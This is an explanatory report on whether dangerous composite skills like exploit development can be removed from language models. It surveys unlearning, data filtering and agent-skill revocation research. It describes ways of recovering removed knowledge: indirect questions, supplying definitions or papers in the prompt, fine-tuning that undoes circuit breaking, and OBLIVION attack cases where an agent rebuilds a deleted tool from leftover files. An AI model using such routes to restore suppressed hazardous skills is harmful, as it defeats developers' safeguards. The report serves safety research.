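In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed a theory of how language models come to combine skills, based on a graph that links each piece of text to the skills needed to understand it. Nayak and Varshney (2024) explain in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* that Arora and Goyal assume the usual scaling rule, so a larger model misunderstands a smaller share of texts. A group of k skills also has an error rate, based on how many of its links lead to texts the model gets wrong. As the model grows, larger groups fall below any fixed error rate, so the model gradually gets better at combining skills.

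Skill-Mix, a benchmark that Arora, Goyal and other researchers published the same year, tests this ability directly. It picks a topic and k skills at random from a list of language skills, such as metaphor, and the model must then write a short text on that topic using all k skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. The researchers argued that it must have been combining skills in ways it had not seen in training, because there are too many combinations for any training set to include them all.

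Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 skills and 100 billion training passages. There are only 499,500 pairs of skills, so training could include every pair many times. But there are about 8.3 trillion groups of five, so if each passage used exactly five skills, training could cover at most 1.2% of them. If each passage used ten skills, it would contain 252 different groups of five, and training could in principle cover them all. But even ten-skill passages could cover fewer than one in a million groups of eight, because there are about 24 billion billion such groups and each passage contains only 45.

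So a model that reliably combines many randomly chosen skills can't be relying on examples of each combination. But the skills in Skill-Mix appear side by side in a few sentences, not in a long sequence where each step depends on the last.

Nayak and Varshney's model describes how new combinations of skills could arise. Two skills are linked if training showed them together often enough and the language model has already learned the simpler skills that both require. If skill A is linked to B, and B is linked to C, the language model can also combine A with C, even if no training text did. It can do a task if a path of links connects every pair of skills the task requires.

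Skills can be connected through other skills even when few pairs are linked directly. In a random graph of 1,000 skills with an average of three links each, only 0.3% of pairs have a direct link, but about 94% of the skills are in a single connected group. If a developer left out of the training data every text that combined noticing a flaw with writing a program to exploit it, that would remove one link, but the model could still connect the two skills through debugging.

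Removal does work in one case under the same model. To acquire an advanced skill, a language model needs all the prerequisite skills and at least one concept connected to the advanced skill. If a developer removes every such concept, the language model can't acquire the skill, but the prerequisites survive as long as other concepts support them. The removed concepts correspond to the remainder. A task that only combines existing skills has no concepts of its own, so the developer has nothing similar to remove. Nayak and Varshney assert the rule about A, B and C instead of testing it on language models, so their model is more a way of thinking about the problem than evidence about how language models behave.

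### Knowing the parts and missing the whole

Early experiments found that language models often failed to combine facts they knew. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked models two-step questions, such as who led a country in the year a certain person was born, and also asked each step separately. The compositionality gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both steps right. For GPT-3 models, the gap was about 40%, and it did not shrink in larger models, even though they knew more facts. It narrowed when the model wrote out the intermediate steps.

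*Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, studied longer tasks, including multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell toward zero as problems got larger. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly matching pieces of calculations they had seen in training, and that small errors accumulated over many steps.

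Skill-Mix and *Faith and Fate* tested GPT-4 in the same year on very different tasks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how well it combines skills. A short text that illustrates five skills can be slightly clumsy and still pass, but one wrong digit makes a multiplication wrong. Exploit development is closer to multiplication in this respect, but the model can run its program and find out that something is wrong.

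Relying on these failures today would be a mistake. Both experiments used models built before developers routinely trained models to reason at length, and Press and colleagues had already found that writing out the steps helped.

### Practice at joining

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a right answer, is a large part of that later training. Researchers disagreed about whether it teaches new skills or only makes a model use its existing skills more reliably. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested this with invented functions that transform a string of characters. The functions had meaningless names, so they could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

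First, the model learned each function separately, until it could produce f(x) without seeing the definition of f. It then trained by reinforcement learning on nested problems such as f(g(x)), with a reward for correct answers. Afterward, it could solve nested problems with new pairs of functions, and problems that nested more functions than those in training. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor ordinary next-token training on the same nested problems had this effect.

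This is a problem for a developer who hopes that a model will be unable to combine abilities it never practised together. Knowing the individual functions was not enough for the model to combine them, but once it had learned to combine some, it could combine others. Yuan and colleagues also found that this ability carried over to a different kind of task, for which the model had learned the individual skills but had never practised combining them.

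If the same holds for programming, a model trained without attack tasks could still get practice at joining the steps of an attack from long projects in ordinary software. This would fit the growth in exploit development between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, neither of which Anthropic trained on cyber tasks. However, nested string functions are much simpler than an attack. The problem states which functions to apply and in what order, whereas someone developing an exploit has to work that out.

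### When other facts give a fact away

Research on removed knowledge has mostly used facts, because it is possible to write down exactly which facts imply which others. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define deep unlearning on this basis. Let K be the facts that a model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R a set of rules for deducing one fact from others. The closure Ω(K without U, R) contains all the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by the rules. Unlearning removes a fact k deeply if

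k is not in Ω(K without U, R)

If the model can no longer state k directly, but k still follows from what remains, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

For example, suppose that a model has to forget that Ann's child is Ben. It also knows five related facts:

- Ann's husband is Carl.
- Ben's father is Carl.
- Carl's child is Ben.
- Ann's child is Dora.
- Ben's sister is Dora.

Suppose too that there are only three rules, which ignore stepfamilies. A woman's child is anyone whose father is her husband, anyone who is her husband's child, and anyone whose sister is her child. The developer then has to block three ways of deriving the target: from the marriage and the fact about Ben's father, from the marriage and the fact about Carl's child, and from the two facts about Dora.

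| Facts deleted besides the target | Number | What the model still knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's husband; Ann's child Dora | 2 | Ben's father and sister; Carl's child |
| Ann's husband; Ben's sister | 2 | Ben's father; Carl's child; Ann's child Dora |
| Ben's father; Carl's child; Ann's child Dora | 3 | Ann's husband; Ben's sister |
| Ben's father; Carl's child; Ben's sister | 3 | Ann's husband; Ann's child Dora |

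Each set is minimal, because putting any of its facts back would let someone deduce the target again. The first two sets delete fewer facts, but the last two keep the fact of Ann's marriage, which may matter more. The developer can't decide which facts to delete by logic alone.

Wu and colleagues score a method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using the minimal set it came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows. If a method removed three facts (the target, Ann's marriage and Ben's father), its recall would be 2/3, because two of them are among the three facts in the first set, counting the target. Its accuracy would also be 2/3, because it needlessly removed one of the three facts outside the set. The target would still follow from the facts about Dora. Whenever recall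 is below 1, at least one way of deducing the target remains.

### The price of forgetting one fact

To test methods on a larger scale, Wu and colleagues invented a family network of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces, and 48 rules. They trained four language models on these facts, then used four unlearning methods to remove each of 55 relationships separately. Removing a single relationship deeply could require deleting more than ten facts. For over half of the relationships, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to delete.

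Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage. But no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best accuracy at a recall of 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, which means losing roughly 160 other facts out of 700 to forget one. Since a recall of 0.8 still leaves a way to deduce the target, even a method that met both thresholds could have failed to remove a fact deeply.

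The damage was mostly to related knowledge. When gradient ascent reached the required recall on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but was only about 0.6 for family relationships. Three of the four methods did better on the larger models, perhaps because those models represented the relationships between facts more accurately.

Wu and colleagues checked which facts the model still knew and applied the rules for it, so none of these scores measures whether the model would make the deduction itself. Treating the model as a perfect reasoner is a sensible precaution if an attacker can ask for the facts one by one and do the deduction. However, it may overstate what a weak model would reveal in answer to a single question.

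### Cutting the routes to a fact

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to choose the supporting facts more carefully in the more recent *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. Their method, DUMIC, searches for chains of facts that lead from the subject of the target to its object. It prompts the model for related facts and also searches the model's internal activity for names missing from its answers. Another language model then checks whether each chain supports the target. Finally, DUMIC deletes a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain it has found.

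Deleting a fact carries a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, from 0 to 1. Suppose that in the family example these penalties are 0.9 for Ann's husband, 0.4 for Ben's father, 0.3 for Carl's child, 0.8 for Ann's child Dora and 0.6 for Ben's sister. The cut with the smallest total penalty, 1.3, deletes Ben's father, Carl's child and Ben's sister. Deleting Ann's husband and Ben's sister would remove one fewer fact, but the total penalty would be 1.5.

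Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, with two models and five unlearning methods. The table shows the results for negative preference optimization (NPO) with retain training. The first score measures how much the supporting chains weakened on average, where 1 means every chain is broken.

| Model and facts deleted | Weakening of chains | Answers on nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
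|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 0.56 | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, minimum cut | 0.88 | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma4-31B, targets only | 0.39 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-31B, all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| Gemma4-31B, minimum cut | 0.58 | 84.4% | 74.4% |

On Qwen, the cut weakened the chains nearly as much as deleting all the supporting facts, while doing much less damage. On Gemma, it preserved nearby facts but left many chains partly intact. Deleting all the supporting facts from Gemma with gradient ascent reduced the scores for nearby facts and reasoning to zero.

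The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. The score for weakening chains on Qwen, averaged over the five unlearning methods, fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The search may have missed more of the routes to the additional facts. For the original 100 targets on Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a search of a graph built from the books found 2,794.

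The same problem is harder for a composite skill. A developer using DUMIC can remove any supporting fact whose loss is acceptable, but the component abilities behind exploit development all have to stay. DUMIC could therefore cut only those routes to the skill that also depend on a remainder beyond those abilities.

### Asking in a different way

A model may also reveal a fact if someone asks an indirect question. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned single facts into questions with six logical structures. One is a chain, where the question is which continent someone's country of citizenship is on, instead of which country it is. Another is elimination, where the model rules out all but one possibility. In a third, the model infers that a claim is false because something that would follow from it is false.

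They report how much of a model's original accuracy each unlearning method removed. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 100% would mean the model got every question wrong, and a negative score means it did better than before unlearning.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backward reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
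| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |
| Attention shifting | 5.8% | −16.3% | 71.0% | −43.9% |

NPO looks fairly effective on direct questions but removed only about a quarter of the model's accuracy on backward reasoning. Indirect questions did not always get around unlearning better than direct ones. RMU, which pushes a model's internal activity on unwanted text toward a random point, worked much better on elimination questions than on direct questions. No single kind of question is enough to test a method, and a developer who tested only direct questions and chains could miss where the method is weakest. Qian and colleagues also found that techniques for recovering forgotten facts often worked better with indirect questions.

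A correct answer to an indirect question doesn't prove that the model deduced it from the forgotten fact. Someone who doesn't know a person's citizenship may still guess their continent from their name. Qian and colleagues limit their conclusions to factual knowledge, and their questions need only a short deduction, so they don't test whether a model can rebuild a procedure.

### Unlearning in models that reason at length

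Another difficulty is that a model can give a wrong final answer after writing out much of the right one in its reasoning trace. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and tested them on questions from the WMDP benchmark, where guessing scores about 25%.

Another model, o3-mini, judged the traces. It passed a trace only if it was irrelevant to the question, and failed any trace that supplied relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right answer. The last column of the table is the average score on three tests of mathematics and science.

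| Model and method | Correct final answers | Traces that failed | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, original | 61.8% | 72.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama-8B, RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% | 49.5% |
| Llama-8B, R²MU | 30.9% | 1.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen-14B, original | 75.7% | 86.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen-14B, RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen-14B, R²MU | 30.7% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

RMU brought the accuracy of both models' final answers close to chance, but between a fifth and a third of their reasoning traces still contained something relevant. It also harmed reasoning, especially in the larger model, whose score on the MATH-500 mathematics test fell from 93.8% to 72.9%. NPO harmed reasoning more, reducing the larger model's scores to zero on all three tests.

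Wang and colleagues first tried to stop the leaks by interfering with the reasoning. They had the model start its answer with an empty reasoning section, and separately they penalized words such as "wait" and "but", which often mark a change of direction in a trace. Neither method helped much. The empty section reduced the share of failed traces for Llama only from 19.7% to 18.9%.

Comparing free reasoning with the empty section also gives a rough test of whether reasoning rebuilds the missing knowledge. The unlearned models scored about the same either way. Llama scored 30.7% with free reasoning and 30.8% with the empty section, and Qwen scored 30.6% and 30.8%. This suggests that reasoning did little to restore answers, even when the traces contained relevant information. But the comparison is imperfect, because the models often went on to reason after the empty section. The questions were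 also multiple-choice and tested specialist knowledge, which a model can't check by experiment.

R²MU, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, applies the same treatment to reasoning traces as RMU applies to ordinary text. It splits each hazardous document into segments, has the model write a trace about each one, and pushes the model's activity on those traces toward the random point. To protect reasoning elsewhere, it keeps activity on a set of mathematical traces close to the original:

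total loss = RMU loss + α × (loss on hazardous traces) + β × (loss on mathematical traces)

Without the last term, Llama scored zero on all three reasoning tests. With both α and β set to 1, R²MU almost eliminated the leaks and kept most of the models' reasoning ability.

Those results are less reassuring for exploit development, since the two losses would conflict more if the model had to keep traces about fixing flaws and forget traces about exploiting them. The protected traces and two of the three reasoning tests were mathematical, so the scores could fail to reflect damage to other kinds of reasoning. General exam scores fell by five to seven points, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the removed knowledge.

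### Reasoning that falls apart

Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, tested R²MU on making models forget fictional authors. On 95% to 100% of questions about those authors, the R²MU model produced garbled or repetitive text and often never finished its reasoning. It revealed nothing about them, but mainly because its output was unreadable. Its score on a combined measure of other abilities also fell from 0.79 to between 0.55 and 0.59.

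The collapse is consistent with the earlier mathematics scores, since it occurred on questions about the forgotten material. But it changes how to interpret the low leak rates. A developer removing hazardous biology might accept a model that breaks down when asked about it. A programming model that breaks down whenever its work resembles an attack could do so in the middle of patching a vulnerability.

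REDaCT leaves the weights unchanged to try to avoid the collapse. A small classifier checks the trace one sentence at a time. When it detects a leak, the system discards that sentence and everything after it, then inserts a corrective embedding, which is a list of numbers that takes the place of words in the model's input. The developer has trained this embedding to steer the model toward responses such as "I don't know". The model then writes a new ending.

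With Llama-8B, REDaCT removed the forbidden content from every final answer and nearly all of it from the traces. The score for other abilities stayed about the same, between 0.77 and 0.79. No responses to questions from the forget set collapsed. REDaCT was slightly less reliable on indirect questions that Maccoby and Wang wrote to draw on several facts at once. On one of three sets of these questions, 7.1% of responses collapsed, although the set was so small that this could be a single response.

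REDaCT suppresses knowledge without removing it, and it depends on individual sentences revealing that knowledge. Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that leaks spread over several sentences may be harder to locate. For example, a trace that develops an exploit might consist entirely of sentences that could appear in a debugging session, so the classifier might detect nothing until the final program.

Models that process both images and text have similar problems. In *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to make two such models forget profiles of people. In one test on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, the leakage score for reasoning about the forgotten profiles was 82.4% before unlearning and 66.2% after R²MU, which also damaged the model's reasoning. Their own method, R-MUSE, steers the model's internal activity while it runs and tries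 to avoid the directions the model uses for reasoning. It preserved reasoning better, but the leakage score was still 48.2%. When they built the steering from final answers alone, the score was 76%, so suppressing an answer did little to suppress the reasoning behind it.

### From deduction to trial and error

Removing facts is an imperfect guide to removing skills. Once enough supporting facts are deleted, a model cannot deduce a missing family relationship, however long it reasons. But a model that lacks one way of completing a programming step may find another. It can write a program, run it, read the error and try again, and each result gives it information that was not in its weights. The list of minimal sets was long even for a family tree, and it may have no definite end for a skill of this kind.

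In other respects, a skill is harder to rebuild than a fact. Someone who knows that Ann's husband is Carl and Ben's father is Carl needs only one step to reach the target fact. To develop an exploit, a model has to find a long sequence of steps among many possible ones and complete every one. Longer reasoning and feedback from tests help, but they take computation, which a developer can measure and sometimes limit.

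Deep unlearning also deletes what supports the target, but removing a composite skill has to leave its components in place. The experiments on facts and reasoning traces therefore can't show how often a model would rebuild a removed procedure from intact abilities. None of them removed a procedure, confirmed that every component still worked, and then gave the model more time to reason.

The string functions from Yuan and colleagues would be a good place to start. A researcher could teach a model several functions and one named, fixed sequence of them, then make it unlearn the sequence and check that it can still apply each function as well as before. The researcher could then ask for the sequence by describing the result it should produce, without naming the functions, and let the model test its attempts. By varying the length of reasoning and the number of tests, the researcher could measure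 how much each helps the model rebuild the sequence.

Researchers should compare the treated model with one that learned the same functions but never the sequence. If both models improved equally with more reasoning, the treated model would be rebuilding the procedure from its parts. If the treated model improved faster, that would suggest some of the removed skill had survived. If it improved more slowly, even though it could still apply every function, unlearning had probably damaged its ability to combine them, and researchers would need to check whether it had also become worse at combining them in other sequences.

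## Rebuilding a removed skill from the prompt, documents and tools

A model that can't deduce a missing fact may still be able to read it in its context. A language model computes each new word from its weights and its context, so a rule in the prompt can affect an answer much as a rule learned in training does. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the model loses the rule once the text leaves its context.

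In-context learning could defeat the most promising way to remove a composite skill, which is to remove only the remainder (whatever the skill needs beyond its component abilities). If someone can write the remainder down, a user can put it back by pasting it into the prompt.

### When a definition is enough

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from regaining a removed concept through its prompt. They imagine a model that knows six basic features: ears, eyes, tail, big, striped and gallops. It builds other concepts from these. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer then completely erases the tiger concept. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, so it can reason about tigers again as soon as someone tells it that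 a tiger is a big striped cat. Erasing "striped" as well would prevent this, but would damage what the model knows about zebras.

The argument has four premises.

1. Other concepts are enough to define the removed one.
2. The model keeps those concepts, because permitted concepts depend on them.
3. The model can apply a definition that it reads in its context.
4. Someone puts the definition there.

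If all four hold, the treated model behaves about as well with the definition as the original did without it:

treated model(definition + question) ≈ original model(question)

Exact unlearning doesn't help. A model retrained without any text about tigers would satisfy the same premises, so the argument applies equally to data filtering. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They report no experiments and acknowledge that models can't perform some tasks perfectly from a description alone.

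Games show when a description is enough. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A model that had lost all knowledge of Nim could make legal moves after reading that sentence. To play perfectly, it would need one more rule: write the pile sizes in binary, take the exclusive-or of the digits in each column, and always leave the opponent with zeros. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the result is

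011 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 101 = 010

The winning move is to take two stones from the first pile, because 001 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 101 = 000. A model that still understood binary and exclusive-or, which programmers use routinely, could follow the rule immediately.

The rules of Go are also short, but Go has no formula for winning like the one for Nim, which can be stated in a few sentences. A model that had lost its skill at Go could read the rules and make legal moves, but it would probably play badly, because skill at Go comes mostly from practice.

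### What a user has to supply

A user who defines a tiger for the model must already know what a tiger is, and gains only the model's reasoning. Because someone has to have the missing facts, removing them from the model gives real protection when they are secret or scarce. It gives much less when they are public, because a user can paste in a research paper without understanding it. In exploit development, the user has to supply the target program anyway, and its source code and documentation may contain many of the facts that an attack depends on. A defender who wanted to patch the program would supply the same files.

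A description also doesn't give a model practice at a long procedure. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of knowledge that people rarely write down. OpenAI and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific prepared the questions, which cover the stages of creating a biological threat. Only people who had tried the laboratory protocol themselves would know the answers to some of them. None of the models tested beat the experts' consensus score of 80%, but all of them beat 63%, the 80th percentile score among experts with PhDs. So the models had picked up or worked out some of what people usually learn by doing, although choosing the right answer is much easier than carrying out the work.

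Lack of practice matters for the part of the remainder that consists of joining steps. In the invented twelve-step attack from earlier, removal makes two special steps less reliable, which lowers the chance of completing the attack from 54% to 5%. If the model fails those steps because it lacks two facts, a prompt that supplies them could bring the chance back to 54%. If it fails because it lacks practice, written instructions might raise its success rate at each special step only to 50%, and it would then complete the attack 15% of the time.

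A company that hosts a model can also screen the text that users supply, though nobody can screen the prompts of someone who runs their own copy. Screening works best when the remainder has a distinctive vocabulary, as much of the biothreat literature does. It works badly for bug reports and patches, because defenders need the same information that attackers can use. Shumailov and colleagues doubt that any filter can be complete, partly because the same passage may be harmful in one context and harmless in another. They also consider teaching the model that some subjects are off limits. But the developer would have to foresee each harmful use, and a refusal could tell a user which information is worth looking for.

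### Giving filtered models the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models they had trained without biothreat documents could use the information in such documents when it was given in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of research papers on the filtered subjects. They asked it for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The closed-book version of the test gave the model being tested only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract.

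| Model | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Close to guessing | Nearly as good as the unfiltered model |
| Filtered, with circuit breaking | Low | Low, even with the answer in the prompt |
| Any of the models, after further training on biothreat papers | Not the main concern of the test | High |

The filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best results may come from combining the supplied text with knowledge learned in training.

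This is good evidence that a model can use facts left out of its training, but weak evidence about skills, because every question was easy for anyone who had read the abstract and none required the model to carry out a procedure. O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book test to a search tool that always finds the right page and never returns anything misleading. A model that had to find the abstract itself would probably do worse.

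Circuit breaking was an attempt to prevent the model from using the text. It trains small add-on modules that scramble the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, by pushing that activity at right angles to what it would have been, while keeping activity on harmless text close to the original. On the open-book test, it gave protection that filtering couldn't, but further training undid that protection. Combining it with filtering is therefore more useful on a hosted model, whose users can't change the weights, than on one that anyone can download.

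A company could also use a filtered model's ability to read by keeping the missing documents in a database that the model can open only for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. In principle, a security company could get attack knowledge back this way while the public got a model without it. But the database would restore only what documents can supply, so it would be less useful if the model also needed practice.

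### When unlearning damages reading

*UnUnlearning* assumes that a model can still use information in its prompt about what it has forgotten. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found that unlearning often damages this ability. They used six methods to make two models forget facts about fictional authors, then asked about those facts with and without the answer in the prompt. On the smaller model, Gemma-2B, the methods lowered scores by 15.5% to 100% when the prompt contained the answer.

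Models treated with RMU scored below 0.05 out of 1 even when given the answer. In one case, the model repeated the syllable "den". This would hinder someone trying to restore a removed skill from documents, but it would hinder a programmer who needed the model to read a bug report just as much.

Peng and colleagues were concerned with copyrighted and personal information, which a user may legitimately supply after a developer has removed it. They added a third term to the usual unlearning loss:

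loss = −a × (error on the forget set) + b × (error on the retain set) + c × (change in answers when the prompt contains the forgotten text)

The constants a, b and c set the weight of each term. The last term penalizes any difference between the treated model and the original. With this term, RMU's score on questions that came with the answer rose to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Across the three modified methods, scores without the answer changed by only about two or three percentage points on average. So a developer can make a model forget short facts without damaging its ability to use them when they are in the prompt.

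The choice is harder for exploit development, because preserving the model's ability to read about attacks leaves a way to supply what was removed, while letting that ability break may make the model less useful for defensive work. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) measured how far such damage spreads, using 100 safe cybersecurity questions close in subject to the hazardous ones in WMDP-Cyber. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and a human expert checked them. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B. ELM trains a model to answer as a novice would.

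| Method | WMDP-Cyber | General exam | Safe cybersecurity questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 58.7% | 96% |
| RMU | 30.4% | 57.6% | 46% |
| ELM | 29.3% | 52.8% | 35% |
| NPO | 32.5% | 42.3% | 56% |

After RMU, the model's score on the general exam fell by about one point, while its score on safe cybersecurity questions fell by 50.

Diamant and colleagues also tested whether adding questions and answers on nearby subjects to the prompt, without the answer to the test question, could bring back forgotten biology. With most methods, scores stayed near the 25% expected from guessing or fell to it. Several treated versions of Llama-3-8B scored exactly 24.67% in more than one condition, so they may have been choosing the same letter every time. That would suggest a general failure on biology questions, which is weak evidence of whether the knowledge was gone.

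ELM gave a very different result on Zephyr-7B. The unlearned model's score on hazardous biology rose from 26.6% to 55.8% when the prompt contained ordinary school and college biology questions. Before unlearning, the score was 65.9%. The unlearned model's score on safe biology questions rose from 28% to 93% when the prompt contained other safe questions. The prompts didn't supply the answers, so much of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

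Text in the prompt can supply knowledge the model lacks or reactivate knowledge that unlearning only suppressed. As with relearning, comparing the model with one that never learned the subject could distinguish these cases.

### Agents that find the material themselves

An agent is a model that works toward a goal by using tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. It can use these tools to add the missing material to its own context, so the user may not need to have or understand that material. O'Brien and colleagues note that search tools may undermine data filtering where harmful information is easy to find.

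A model that has lost a concept may lack the word needed to search for it, and may fail to identify a useful page. But in programming, an error message or manual often contains the word. The agent can also run the target program to test how it behaves in unusual conditions, which may reveal information that nobody has published.

Keeping notes can also make up for some of an agent's lack of practice. An agent that records which approaches failed can avoid them in its next session by reading its notes, even though its weights haven't changed. Notes that apply only to one program are a poor substitute for training, but general lessons about organizing a long task could help with others. None of the experiments on unlearned or filtered models in this section gave a model these tools and measured how much of a removed skill came back.

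Tools also make screening harder. A company has to check web pages, program output and old notes as well as the user's words. In exploit development, most of this material could come from ordinary debugging, so blocking all of it would make the agent useless for maintenance.

### Skills left behind in an agent's files

In agent software, a "skill" can also mean a set of instructions or a small program that the agent loads when needed. The system lists these skills in a registry, and an administrator can revoke one by deleting its entry. In *OBLIVION* (2026), Shan, Qian and colleagues studied whether an agent could then rebuild the skill from the remaining helper programs, tool descriptions (schemas), memory entries and records of earlier tasks.

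Each attack case specifies material left over after the skill was removed and a way for the agent to rebuild the skill from it. For instance, the agent might read a record of an old task, work out what the deleted tool did, and write a new entry in the tool registry. An attack succeeds only if the agent produces a particular result, such as a saved helper program or a new tool entry, and reading about the skill isn't enough. The cases run in a test environment with dummy data, and actions outside it are simulated.

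Their remedy, OBLIVION, first searches the agent's files, memory, task records, registry and schemas for leftovers of the removed skill, and deletes or disables them. It then labels anything the agent derives from leftovers the search missed, and tracks the label from step to step. If labeled material is about to become a permanent or usable skill, OBLIVION either blocks the action or flags it and lets it continue. The agent can therefore still read or summarize an old file for harmless work.

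The main test had 160 cases, including 88 attacks and 64 ordinary tasks. An earlier set of fixed rules served as a comparison.

| | Successful attacks, out of 88 | Ordinary tasks passed | Cases blocked | Cases only flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 88 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier rules | 66 | 98.4% | 13 | 9 |
| OBLIVION | 10 | 100% | 13 | 73 |

With a remedy, the success rate fell from 100% to 11.4%, and in a separate set of 30 attacks it fell from 100% to 20%. The rates without a remedy show that rebuilding is possible, but they aren't estimates of how often it would happen in practice, because Shan and colleagues designed each case to include leftovers and a path to a working skill.

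The rates with the remedy are probably too optimistic. OBLIVION blocked no more cases than the earlier rules did, and most of the difference is in cases it only flagged. With the earlier rules, the number of failed attacks (22) equals the number of cases blocked or flagged, which suggests that the test counts flagged attacks as failed. If the system stopped only the 13 attacks it blocked, 75 of the 88 would have succeeded. Shan and colleagues caution that flags are not evidence of enforcement in a working system.

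Their results on harmless tasks that resemble an attack are also less favorable than they appear in the table. On 128 of these tasks, the agent passed 84.4% without a remedy and 74.2% with OBLIVION. A more aggressive combination of deletion and blocking reduced the pass rate to 18.8%.

Shan and colleagues say they aren't trying to make a model's weights forget anything. A skill stored in files is in some ways easier to remove than one stored in weights, because an administrator can search the files, delete them and check that they are gone. But if the model has the component abilities to rewrite a deleted helper program, deleting the files only slows it down.

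Unlearning has the opposite weakness, because it changes the model's weights but not the files an agent can use. If a developer removed exploit development from the weights but left a finished exploit in the agent's workspace, the agent could still run it, even though it could no longer write one.

A developer can find out where a skill comes from by testing the original model and the treated model, each with an empty workspace and with the old files. If the treated model fails with an empty workspace but succeeds with the old files, it is getting what it lost from the files. If it succeeds in both cases, either the skill is still in the weights or the model can rebuild it from the abilities it kept.
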